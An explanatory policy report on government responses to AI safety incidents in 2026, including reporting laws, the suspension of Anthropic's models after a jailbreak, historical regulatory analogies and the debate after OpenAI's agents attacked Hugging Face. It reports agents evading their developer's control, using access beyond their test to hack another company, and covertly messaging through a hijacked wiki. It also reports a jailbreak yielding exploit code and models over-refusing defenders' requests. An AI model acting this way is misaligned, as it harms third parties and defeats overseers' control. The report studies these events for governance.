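Governments can respond to an AI safety incident only once they know about it, so the first official step is usually notification, in which a developer tells a public body what has happened. But OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face until 20 July 2026, a week after the attack had ended, so it could not have alerted officials in time to stop the attack, whatever the law required. The second step is restriction, which means suspending a model, service or supplier until somebody understands the fault.

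### Who has to report, and how soon

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. One covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run power grids. The other covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. California and New York have their own laws for frontier developers.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Position in December 2026 |
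|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most other cases | No practical effect before December 2027 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for most other cases | Voluntary |
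| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

The delay in the first row comes from the EU's July 2026 amendment to the AI Act. Under the new timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, the article on incident reporting has applied since August, but the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. A duty to report incidents in high-risk systems has little effect before then, and the law firm Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the postponed obligations. The amendment did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review.

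The code of practice defines "without undue delay" as a set number of days for the developers that have signed it. Most large Western developers have signed, but Meta refused. The European Commission has also published a reporting template and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. New York's legislators amended the RAISE Act to follow California's law closely but kept the act's shorter reporting deadline.

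The models evaded OpenAI's control in the July incident, but a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53, Mission Local reported. The wording of the law probably explains why. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer can count without any injury, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.

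European law may have a similar gap. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the AI Act exempts testing done before a model reaches the market. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, because OpenAI released it widely on 9 July, the day the attack began. OpenAI has sent the Commission a report about a different episode, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. The Commission would not say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

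The existing deadlines would not have made OpenAI disclose earlier in July, even if they had applied. OpenAI made its discovery on 20 July and went public the next day, whereas the code's five-day limit would have run until 25 July and California's 15-day limit until 4 August. A duty to report near misses might have helped more, because a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, twelve days before the attack.

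Financial supervisors may also learn of an incident late, because developers send these reports to the EU's AI Office or to California's emergency officials. New York is a partial exception, since it is placing its new AI office inside the department that supervises banks and insurers. Elsewhere, a supervisor's first warning may come from a bank. Under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, banks have to report a major incident within 24 hours of noticing it. But a bank whose AI model starts giving wrong answers may not know that the same model is failing at other banks.

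### Harms that have no starting date

Every deadline in the table runs from the discovery of an event. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when there is no event to discover. They used rules from AI, finance, public health and other fields to develop eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response, then applied them to ten documented cases. Under these criteria, five cases warranted escalation, two a lower-level alert and three no action. The criteria worked reliably for sudden, severe events such as a state-backed hacking campaign, but harms that build up gradually were much harder to classify.

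Some of these harms consist of many small incidents. At its peak, the Grok chatbot's image generator was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. One image would probably not rate as a serious incident on a severity scale, but millions together would. SB 53 refers to harm from "a single incident" and has no rule for adding incidents together. DORA, by contrast, requires banks to combine incidents that share a root cause.

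It is even harder to decide when psychological harm should trigger a report, because in a large population some people are always affected. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Developers would be reporting constantly if any such harm triggered a report, but never if the trigger had to be a distinct event.

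Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing the idea of a tolerance from finance, where firms expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed an agreed level. Suppose 0.07 per cent of weekly users normally show warning signs, and a developer has to report if the rate stays above 0.09 per cent (an invented threshold) for four weeks. With about 700 million weekly users, that would mean about 140,000 more people than usual showing warning signs. The rise would also give officials a date to count from.

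The idea needs better data than anyone now has. Developers define psychological harm differently and publish figures only occasionally, and a rise in the figures could reflect better detection. Classifying the ten cases also relied on judgement. The framework escalated both the Grok case and the psychological one, although neither reached the required severity in any single category of harm.

### The American response to Mythos

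The US government's response to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026 is the fullest example so far of official action in the first days. The response was precautionary, since nobody had reported any harm.

In early April Anthropic announced that a new model, Mythos Preview, could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to selected companies so that they could fix their systems first. On Tuesday 7 April the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called the heads of several of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting about the risk, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). The Bank of Canada met Canada's major banks three days later. Governments can arrange such meetings quickly because they need no legal authority. The American meeting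 was also easier to arrange because many of the bankers were already in Washington for another event.

The next step was the White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other partners received them. It also created a clearing house, run with industry, to coordinate work on finding software vulnerabilities and distributing patches. Under the order, none of these provisions may be read as authority for mandatory licensing.

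#### The order of 12 June

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on one company, Anthropic. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of a new model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software weaknesses and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

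At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The company had no listed shares then. If the same letter arrived at the same time on a Friday now, investors would have the weekend to consider it before regular trading resumed.

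The order rested on two grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first lets the department place interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. The department uses this power by writing privately to a company. It had often sent similar letters about chip exports to China, but never one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

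Treating the use of a model over the internet as an export was also new. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to bring such access under export controls. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers.

On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

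According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company in return trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and computing power for joint research.

#### Did the order prevent any harm?

Anthropic asked eight other models, most of them less capable, to write the same demonstration code, and all eight succeeded. If that result is right, the order removed only one source of a danger that other models still posed. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, and the government published neither the order nor its evidence, so outsiders cannot properly weigh the two sides. The officials' worry was also reasonable, because Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding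 and exploiting weaknesses than all but the most skilled human experts, and on 12 June nobody in government could rule out that the jailbreak would unlock more of that ability.

The choice of target also caused suspicion, because the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) observed that the government now considered the company too dangerous for use by either the government or foreigners.

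At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol first to a small group of partners in late June, then to everyone else on 9 July after talks about its safeguards. The government denied running a licensing system, according to *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). The June order probably influenced companies that never received one, because a developer that has just seen a competitor lose its main product for more than two weeks has a strong reason to agree to a request.

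### Powers over models, services and suppliers

The Commerce Department turned to export law because the United States has no federal law designed to suspend an unsafe AI model. Just Security concluded that, without broader safety rules, the department may be able to issue only private, one-off orders. The Pentagon's label, by contrast, keeps a supplier out of defence work but does not stop anyone else from using its models. A federal appeals court upheld the label in September 2026, although a court in California had found a parallel one unconstitutional, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

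None of this fits a loss of control inside a laboratory very well. In July the agents were in an internal test, and OpenAI paused some of its training voluntarily. An order like the one of 12 June would have barred foreign staff from working with the models. That could have badly disrupted research, but American staff could have continued the same test.

The EU has the clearest powers on paper. A July 2026 amendment put its AI Office in charge of most AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. The office can demand information, enter and seal premises, order companies to preserve data, and restrict, withdraw or recall a system. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can charge it up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The AI Act separately lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict or withdraw the model itself, and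 fine the developer if it refuses.

European procedure is slower than sending a letter, as American officials can. The AI Office has to notify national authorities before it takes a system off their markets, and it has to share preliminary findings with a company before it formally finds a breach. When a national authority asks it to step in, the office has up to four months to answer. Its powers to preserve evidence and inspect premises are therefore likely to matter more in the first week than its power to order a recall.

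#### Britain's critical third parties

Under British law, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten financial stability. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority can then set standards for the supplier's services, require it to report incidents and, as a last resort, restrict what it provides to financial firms. These powers would suit the accidental failure of an AI service that many banks use, but they would not let regulators switch off a model for the general public.

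The rules took effect in January 2025, but by April 2026 the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. Meg Hillier, the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee, complained that the powers were "sitting unused", Reuters reported. A minister said the first decisions should come before the end of the year. The EU has moved faster with a similar scheme under DORA. In November 2025 it named 19 critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is developing frontier models.

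A designation takes months of analysis and consultation, so it helps in an emergency only if it is already in place. The same is true of the contact lists, reporting formats and test results that come with it.

#### China's emergency plans

China's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, includes AI safety alongside hazards such as epidemics and cyberattacks. Since November 2025, Chinese operators of critical infrastructure have had to report significant cybersecurity incidents within one hour, and most other network operators within four. Regulators can also order a company to suspend a generative AI service over a serious violation or one the company refuses to correct.

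These deadlines are far shorter than the Western ones, but they cover cybersecurity incidents, not every failure of an AI system. A very early report also contains less information. In the first four hours after discovering the July intrusion, Hugging Face could have reported an attack but could not have named OpenAI.

### Two suspensions in other industries

Aviation and road transport regulators have more practice suspending a technology than any AI regulator does. The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX and the suspension of Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, differ from the June order in speed, legal basis and the conditions for returning to service.

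| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Boeing 737 MAX in the US | Cruise in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A jailbreak, with no known harm | Two crashes that killed 346 people | One pedestrian seriously injured |
| Time to suspension | 3 days after release | 3 days after the second crash | 22 days after the accident |
| Legal basis | Export controls | Emergency order under aviation law | State permit rules |
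| Length | 18 days | 20 months | Never lifted for driverless cars |
| Conditions of return | Negotiated privately | Published technical requirements | Steps set by the regulator |

One Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. China grounded the model the day after the second crash, and the EU the day after that. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), at first insisted that it had no evidence to justify a grounding. It grounded the model on 13 March, when satellite data and wreckage showed similarities between the two flights.

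The FAA let the 737 MAX return to service in November 2020, after Boeing had rewritten the flight-control software and changed some of the wiring. Pilots needed simulator training, and airlines had to test-fly each stored aircraft. Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023. An AI developer that sells worldwide could likewise satisfy one government while another keeps its ban.

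On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had at first shown it only the video up to the initial stop. Cruise disputed this. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

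Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, so the suspension was narrower than the one Anthropic faced. But the company never recovered its driverless permits in California, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. The argument over the video probably hurt Cruise's standing with its regulator as much as the accident did, and a developer that hides part of an AI incident should expect similar damage.

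Both regulators had an advantage that AI officials lack. Aircraft and driverless taxis need approval before they can carry passengers, so the authorities could withdraw that approval and already had engineers who knew the product. Investigators could also trace the 737 MAX crashes to a particular control system. Anthropic's new filter blocks one technique for getting round the safeguards, but this falls far short of showing that the model is safe.

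### Acting too fast or too late

Officials usually have to choose before they know whether a model is dangerous. A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suspension is worth its cost if

p × s × H > C

where p is the probability that the model is dangerous, H is the daily harm it would cause if so, s is the share of that harm that suspension would prevent, and C is the daily cost of suspending it. Suppose suspension would cost $50 million a day, a dangerous model would cause $2 billion of harm a day, and suspension would prevent all of it. Officials should then act if they think the probability of danger is above 50 ÷ 2,000, or 2.5 per cent. (The figures are invented.)

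The threshold is much higher if suspension prevents little of the harm. If attackers can do 90 per cent of the damage with other models, s is 0.1 and the threshold rises to 25 per cent. If they can do 98 per cent of it, the threshold is 125 per cent, so suspension cannot be worthwhile however worried officials are. The dispute over Fable 5 was largely about s. Anthropic used its test of eight other models to argue that s was close to zero.

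For a loss of control, s could be close to one if the agents run only on the developer's computers and the developer can still shut them down. For a dangerous model whose files thousands of people have already downloaded, s is close to zero, because no government can recall every copy. Officials therefore have the most reason to act early against a runaway agent at a single company, although their legal powers are weakest in that case.

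The cost C is also easy to underestimate, because defenders lose the model too. Kahn and Forlini report that during the July attack, Hugging Face used a Chinese model to analyse the intrusion because American models kept refusing requests that looked like hacking. Switching off a model that banks or trading firms rely on could also disrupt companies that the incident had not affected. Supervisors can halt trading and lend to banks, as the previous section described, but neither measure restores access to the model.

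Waiting to act can also be dangerous. After the first 737 MAX crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second crash, three months after the analysis, killed 157 people.

#### Proposals for an incident regime

Several proposals aim to make this choice less risky. Arnold and Llerena argue that the July incident shows a need for better rules on sharing information. Gomez and colleagues want a short list of events that developers must report before any harm is confirmed, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), help with a biological weapon, or loss of control. The idea comes from international health rules, which require governments to report even one case of smallpox. A similar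 rule would have required OpenAI to report the July incident even though nobody was hurt.

Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy the technique is to find. The first score is close to s in the formula. With agreed scores, officials could reserve a full suspension for the worst cases and ask for a repair in the others. But companies would be helping to write the standard officials use to decide when those companies' products come off the market. A scale for jailbreaks also would not have covered the July incident, in which no outsider bypassed a safeguard.

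Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models if the law sets out a fair and transparent process. Officials published neither their reasons for the June order nor the conditions for lifting it. Publishing both would have taken them little time and let customers judge whether to wait for Fable 5 or move to another model.

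## When accidents lead to new laws

The American order against Anthropic in June 2026 lasted 18 days, but a law can shape an industry for decades. Legislators sometimes pass one within months of a disaster, while other disasters just as grave have led to almost no new law. Political scientists attribute much of the difference to conditions that existed before the accident, such as whether somebody had already drafted a bill.

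### Problems, drafts and political opportunity

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, set out the best-known theory in a 1984 book about the US federal government. He described policymaking as three separate streams. The problem stream contains the issues that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream contains proposals that civil servants, academics and interest groups draft and revise for years. The politics stream covers elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. A major new law becomes likely only when the three come together in what Kingdon called a window of opportunity.

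Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, emphasise that attention can shift to a new problem overnight, while a workable proposal takes years because its backers have to convince others that it is feasible, affordable and acceptable to voters. Kingdon called this softening. Advocates therefore prepare their solutions early and wait for a suitable problem, though most windows of opportunity close before anyone uses them.

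Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, looked more closely at focusing events, the visible harms that move a problem up the political agenda. Under his definition, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) applies to Covid-19, a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It harms a particular place or community, or reveals the possibility of such harm, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland wrote of "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract. *During Disaster* adds that a single event seldom opens a policy window, and that officials more often act after several similar events.

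If Kingdon is right, any new law that follows an AI incident will consist largely of provisions drafted before it, and even a terrible incident will change little if no draft exists or the government is hostile. Birkland's work implies that a sudden loss of control will get more attention than a slow harm such as dependence on chatbots, and that a third incident may matter more than the first.

The July 2026 incident fits Birkland's definition fairly well. It was sudden and rare, it suggested that worse harms were possible, and most officials learned of OpenAI's role on the same day as everyone else. But the main victim was one technology company, so there was no large group of injured people to campaign for a law.

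Both theories explain past laws better than they predict new ones. Once a law has passed, a researcher can nearly always find a policy window to explain it. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) acknowledges a related criticism, that researchers use Kingdon's terms but not his definitions. A planner can reduce the hindsight problem by writing down in advance which drafts exist, who holds power and who would oppose them.

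### Thalidomide and the American drug law of 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the American drug industry in 1959, mainly because he thought medicines cost too much. His 1961 bill would have required companies to prove that their drugs worked and to license their patents to competitors after three years, for a fee of 8 per cent. It would also have given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) control over claims in drug advertising.

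The bill met strong opposition. *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) describes how drug companies advertised against it in popular magazines and presented it as an attack on free enterprise. The American Medical Association, which relied on drug advertising for much of its income, argued that only practising doctors could judge whether a drug worked. President Kennedy's administration withdrew its support. The journalist Morton Mintz recalls in Nieman Reports' *Voyages of Discovery Into New Media* that in early summer 1962, Kefauver's opponents gutted the bill at a meeting he knew nothing about.

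Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Its German maker withdrew it in November 1961. FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey had refused to approve it because the safety data were too weak. Most Americans had still heard nothing about the drug eight months after the withdrawal, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*.

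One of Kefauver's aides then gave the Washington Post a tip about Kelsey, and the paper ran Mintz's story on its front page on 15 July 1962. It soon emerged that the American licensee had given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for supposed trials. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that about 20,000 patients received them, at least 207 of whom were pregnant. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* attributes 17 American births of deformed infants to the drug. Both houses of Congress passed a revised bill unanimously on 2 October, and Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the story ran.

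The result supports Kingdon, because the new law's central demand, proof that a drug works, came from the 1961 bill and had little to do with thalidomide, an effective but dangerous sedative. The FDA added provisions on safety. The industry still had enough influence to remove the patent and price rules, which had been Kefauver's original purpose and would have cost it most. The case also complicates Birkland's picture of an event that simply happens. The disaster had been public knowledge in Europe for months, but it became a focusing event in the United States only when people trying to save the bill told a newspaper about it.

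### Three Mile Island and the regulator's own rules

The Three Mile Island reactor accident of March 1979 had no detectable effect on anyone's health, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It still led to sweeping changes in emergency planning, operator training, control-room design and radiation protection. The NRC, which already had the power to write binding rules, made almost all of these changes.

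President Carter's commission of inquiry, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners. Carter kept the existing structure, but replaced the chairman and asked Congress to strengthen the post, according to Bowdoin College's *President Carter’s Measured Response*. He also repeated his support for nuclear power. The NRC's budget rose 30 per cent, from $325.8 million to $423 million, although high inflation would have offset part of the increase.

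The NRC published its action plan in May 1980, 14 months after the accident. The plan eventually had 176 items. Because progress was hard to follow, the GAO recommended a one-time, item-by-item report to Congress, which the NRC delivered in January 1987. Some ideas that needed new legislation did not advance. One was an industry consortium to run the plants of utilities that could not meet the stricter requirements. The NRC later recorded that it had never asked Congress for such a law.

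*Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* gives Congress more credit, arguing that both legislation and regulatory standards became stricter between 1979 and 1985. A 1980 law, for example, tied new operating licences to emergency plans. But the role of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission matters most for AI, because the United States has no federal body with comparable powers over frontier developers and would first need a law to tighten standards in a similar way. The EU's AI Office is closer to having such powers.

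### Fukushima and the German phase-out

Germany had already decided once to give up nuclear power before the 2011 disaster in Japan, so its decision to do so afterward was less sudden than it looked. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had passed a phase-out law in 2002. Angela Merkel's government weakened it in late 2010 by extending the reactors' lives by 12 years on average. After the accident, Merkel mostly had to restore a policy that officials and power companies knew well.

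Political conditions in Germany also favoured a nuclear phase-out. The country had a strong Green party and, since the 1970s, a large anti-nuclear movement. Sixteen days after the Fukushima accident, the Greens and Social Democrats won the state of Baden-Württemberg, which Merkel's party had governed for 58 years. On 30 June 2011, 111 days after the accident, parliament voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The power companies sued and eventually received about €2.4 billion in compensation. An energy crisis delayed the last closures until April 2023.

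Few other governments followed Germany. Italian voters blocked a planned return to nuclear power in June 2011, and Swiss voters approved a ban on new reactors in 2017 but let the existing ones run. France and Britain kept their programmes. The American regulator approved two new reactors in Georgia less than a year after the accident. Japan shut its reactors for checks, created a new regulator and began restarting plants under stricter rules in 2015. Japan thus kept nuclear power despite the disaster, while Germany abandoned it without having suffered any damage. Domestic politics explains this difference much better than the amount of harm does.

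### An explosion that changed little

On 17 April 2013 a fertiliser store caught fire and exploded in the town of West, Texas. The explosion killed 15 people, most of them volunteer firefighters and other emergency workers, and injured more than 260. A wooden building at the store held tonnes of ammonium nitrate, which can detonate in a fire.

A remedy had been available since 2002, when the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, recommended that federal safety regulations cover more chemicals that react dangerously. Yet Congress passed no law on storing ammonium nitrate safely. Texas passed a modest law on storage and inspections in 2015. The Environmental Protection Agency finished a tighter general rule on chemical accidents in January 2017, almost four years after the explosion, but left ammonium nitrate off the list of chemicals it covers. The next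 administration repealed most of the rule in 2019, and the one after that restored much of it in 2024.

Several things worked against reform. The explosion came two days after the Boston Marathon bombing, which dominated the news. Chemical and farm-supply companies opposed stricter rules, and the people who suffered most lived in one town of fewer than 3,000. In 2016 federal investigators announced that somebody had started the fire deliberately, a finding that others dispute. Reform could stall in the same way after an AI-enabled attack, as attention shifts from the safety of the product to the search for a culprit.

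A bill can also fail when it is already drafted and has public attention. A few hours before the explosion in West, the US Senate blocked wider background checks on gun buyers, four months after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The proposal won 54 of the 60 votes it needed. DeLeo and colleagues observe that school shootings often attract attention without changing policy. On such divisive subjects, each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem.

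| Accident | What already existed | Organised interests | Time to the main decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, US | Kefauver's bill of 1961 | Drug companies and the doctors' association opposed the bill | 87 days from the newspaper story | Law requiring proof that drugs work |
| Three Mile Island | A regulator with broad powers | Utilities and anti-nuclear groups disagreed | 14 months | Action plan, with few new laws |
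| Fukushima, in Germany | Phase-out law of 2002 | Strong anti-nuclear movement against power companies | 111 days | Law closing all reactors |
| West, Texas | Recommendation of 2002 | Chemical and farm-supply companies opposed new rules | Almost 4 years | Federal rule, mostly repealed in 2019 |

The explosion in Texas killed more people than the accident at Three Mile Island but led to far less change, so the death toll alone is a poor guide to what legislators will do. These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, so they cannot show how often accidents lead to laws. Legislators also act without waiting for an accident. The EU passed its AI Act and California passed SB 53 before any AI incident as striking as the one in July 2026.

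### The warning-shot debate

For years, some AI security experts had expected governments to regulate only after a real incident, a "Three Mile Island for AI". On 22 July 2026, the day after OpenAI's admission, Kahn and Forlini asked several specialists whether this was such an incident.

Those who expected new rules had good reasons. Peter Wallich, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, pointed out that people had often dismissed the danger of AI models choosing harmful actions by themselves as science fiction, which was now harder to do. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge doubted that the incident alone would bring regulation, but thought it might together with the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos a few months earlier. His view is close to the finding that opportunities for new laws arise through accumulated experience. Mythos had also worried the director of the CIA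 and the head of the National Security Agency, who have more influence with a Republican administration than safety campaigners do.

Proposals for new rules were also ready. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, immediately called for mandatory independent testing and disclosure of security incidents. The White House was already reviewing a plan for an industry body modelled on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. The incident had also exposed a gap, since most existing rules, Wallich noted, do not cover models that developers use only internally.

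The main reasons to doubt that new laws would follow were political. The Trump administration had come to office intending to remove AI rules. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that would keep out smaller competitors. Opponents of regulation had their own draft, a September 2025 bill that would temporarily suspend state AI laws, according to Common Dreams, a progressive American news site. They could also point to China, where Moonshot had released its powerful Kimi K3 model days before OpenAI's admission.

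Experts also disagreed about what the incident meant. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to words such as "rogue" because people had given the models both the task they were pursuing and the access they used. On this view, the fault lay in how OpenAI designed and contained its test, and the remedy would be ordinary security engineering. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face concluded that defenders need wider access to unrestricted open models like the one his staff had used. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford expected governments to restrict open models instead, and thought they would then owe companies more help with their defence.

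The facts also came out slowly. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, publicly pressed the company for details (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. The report appeared five weeks after the admission, when many people had probably stopped paying attention.

### What governments had done by December 2026

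By early December, governments and legislators had produced proposals, a task force and pledges after the July incident, but no national legislature appears to have passed a law in response to it.

Members of Congress introduced the July bill that named the incident and proposed a "kill switch" for rogue AI. In September, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders made the most ambitious proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI far more capable than humans and systems with listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

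By November Casar was describing a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as a priority for the next Congress. That looks like softening in Kingdon's sense, though Casar may have only wanted to begin with one part of the bill. Sanders still demanded the full ban in early December and called AI a "national emergency", Newsweek reported.

President Trump's position shifted repeatedly. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. A task force can advise, coordinate agencies and prepare drafts, but it cannot create new legal duties for developers by itself. In early November Trump told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long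 as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, Al Jazeera reported, but his appeal is not binding.

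Some legal changes from these months have older origins. New York's legislators had passed the RAISE Act before the incident, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on laws already in force. Even the new proposals may have been prompted as much by the industry leaders' warnings in September, or by Mythos, as by the attack on Hugging Face.

#### Has the prediction failed?

OpenAI's admission has so far drawn attention, as the optimists expected, but has not led to binding law, which the doubters predicted. It is too early to settle the argument. By 5 December, 137 days had passed since the admission. Congress took less time than that to act after the thalidomide story, as did the German parliament after Fukushima, but both were unusually fast. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of March 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress over oil pollution, yet it took almost 17 months, until August 1990,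 for President Bush to sign the resulting law.

The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump will still be able to veto bills, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. According to Kingdon's theory, Congress would therefore be more likely to pass a modest law that a president worried about hackers could sign, with provisions that already exist elsewhere, such as the incident reporting in SB 53. A law requiring outside checks on models in internal use would be stronger evidence that the July incident mattered, because the incident exposed the lack of such checks. If Congress passes nothing by the end of 2027 despite further incidents, there will be little evidence left for the view that a warning shot would bring regulation.

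### Overreaction and the cost of waiting

Laws written after an accident can be too strict or solve the wrong problem. The FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the 1962 law and 15.7 a year in the decade after it, according to Tantibanchachai. Critics blamed the law for delaying useful medicines and raising prices. But part of the fall was intended, since companies could no longer sell drugs without showing that they worked, and the figures do not measure how many good drugs patients lost.

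*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the 1962 law an example of "crisis-driven regulatory panic". It objects in particular to the reliance on animal tests. Laboratories mostly use rats and mice, whose unborn young thalidomide does not deform, so these tests would have missed the drug that caused the alarm. Thalidomide does harm rabbit embryos, so the choice of animal was at least as much to blame as animal testing itself.

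Germany's nuclear phase-out did a different kind of harm. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2019) estimates that burning more coal in place of nuclear power caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The figure depends on what Germany would otherwise have built and burned, but it shows how a safety measure can replace one danger with a less visible one.

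An AI law modelled too closely on the events of July 2026 would focus on sealing off test environments. That would do little against criminals who use a model they have downloaded, or against a faulty update to a service that thousands of hospitals and banks rely on. A broad ban on models that can hack would weaken defenders as well as attackers.

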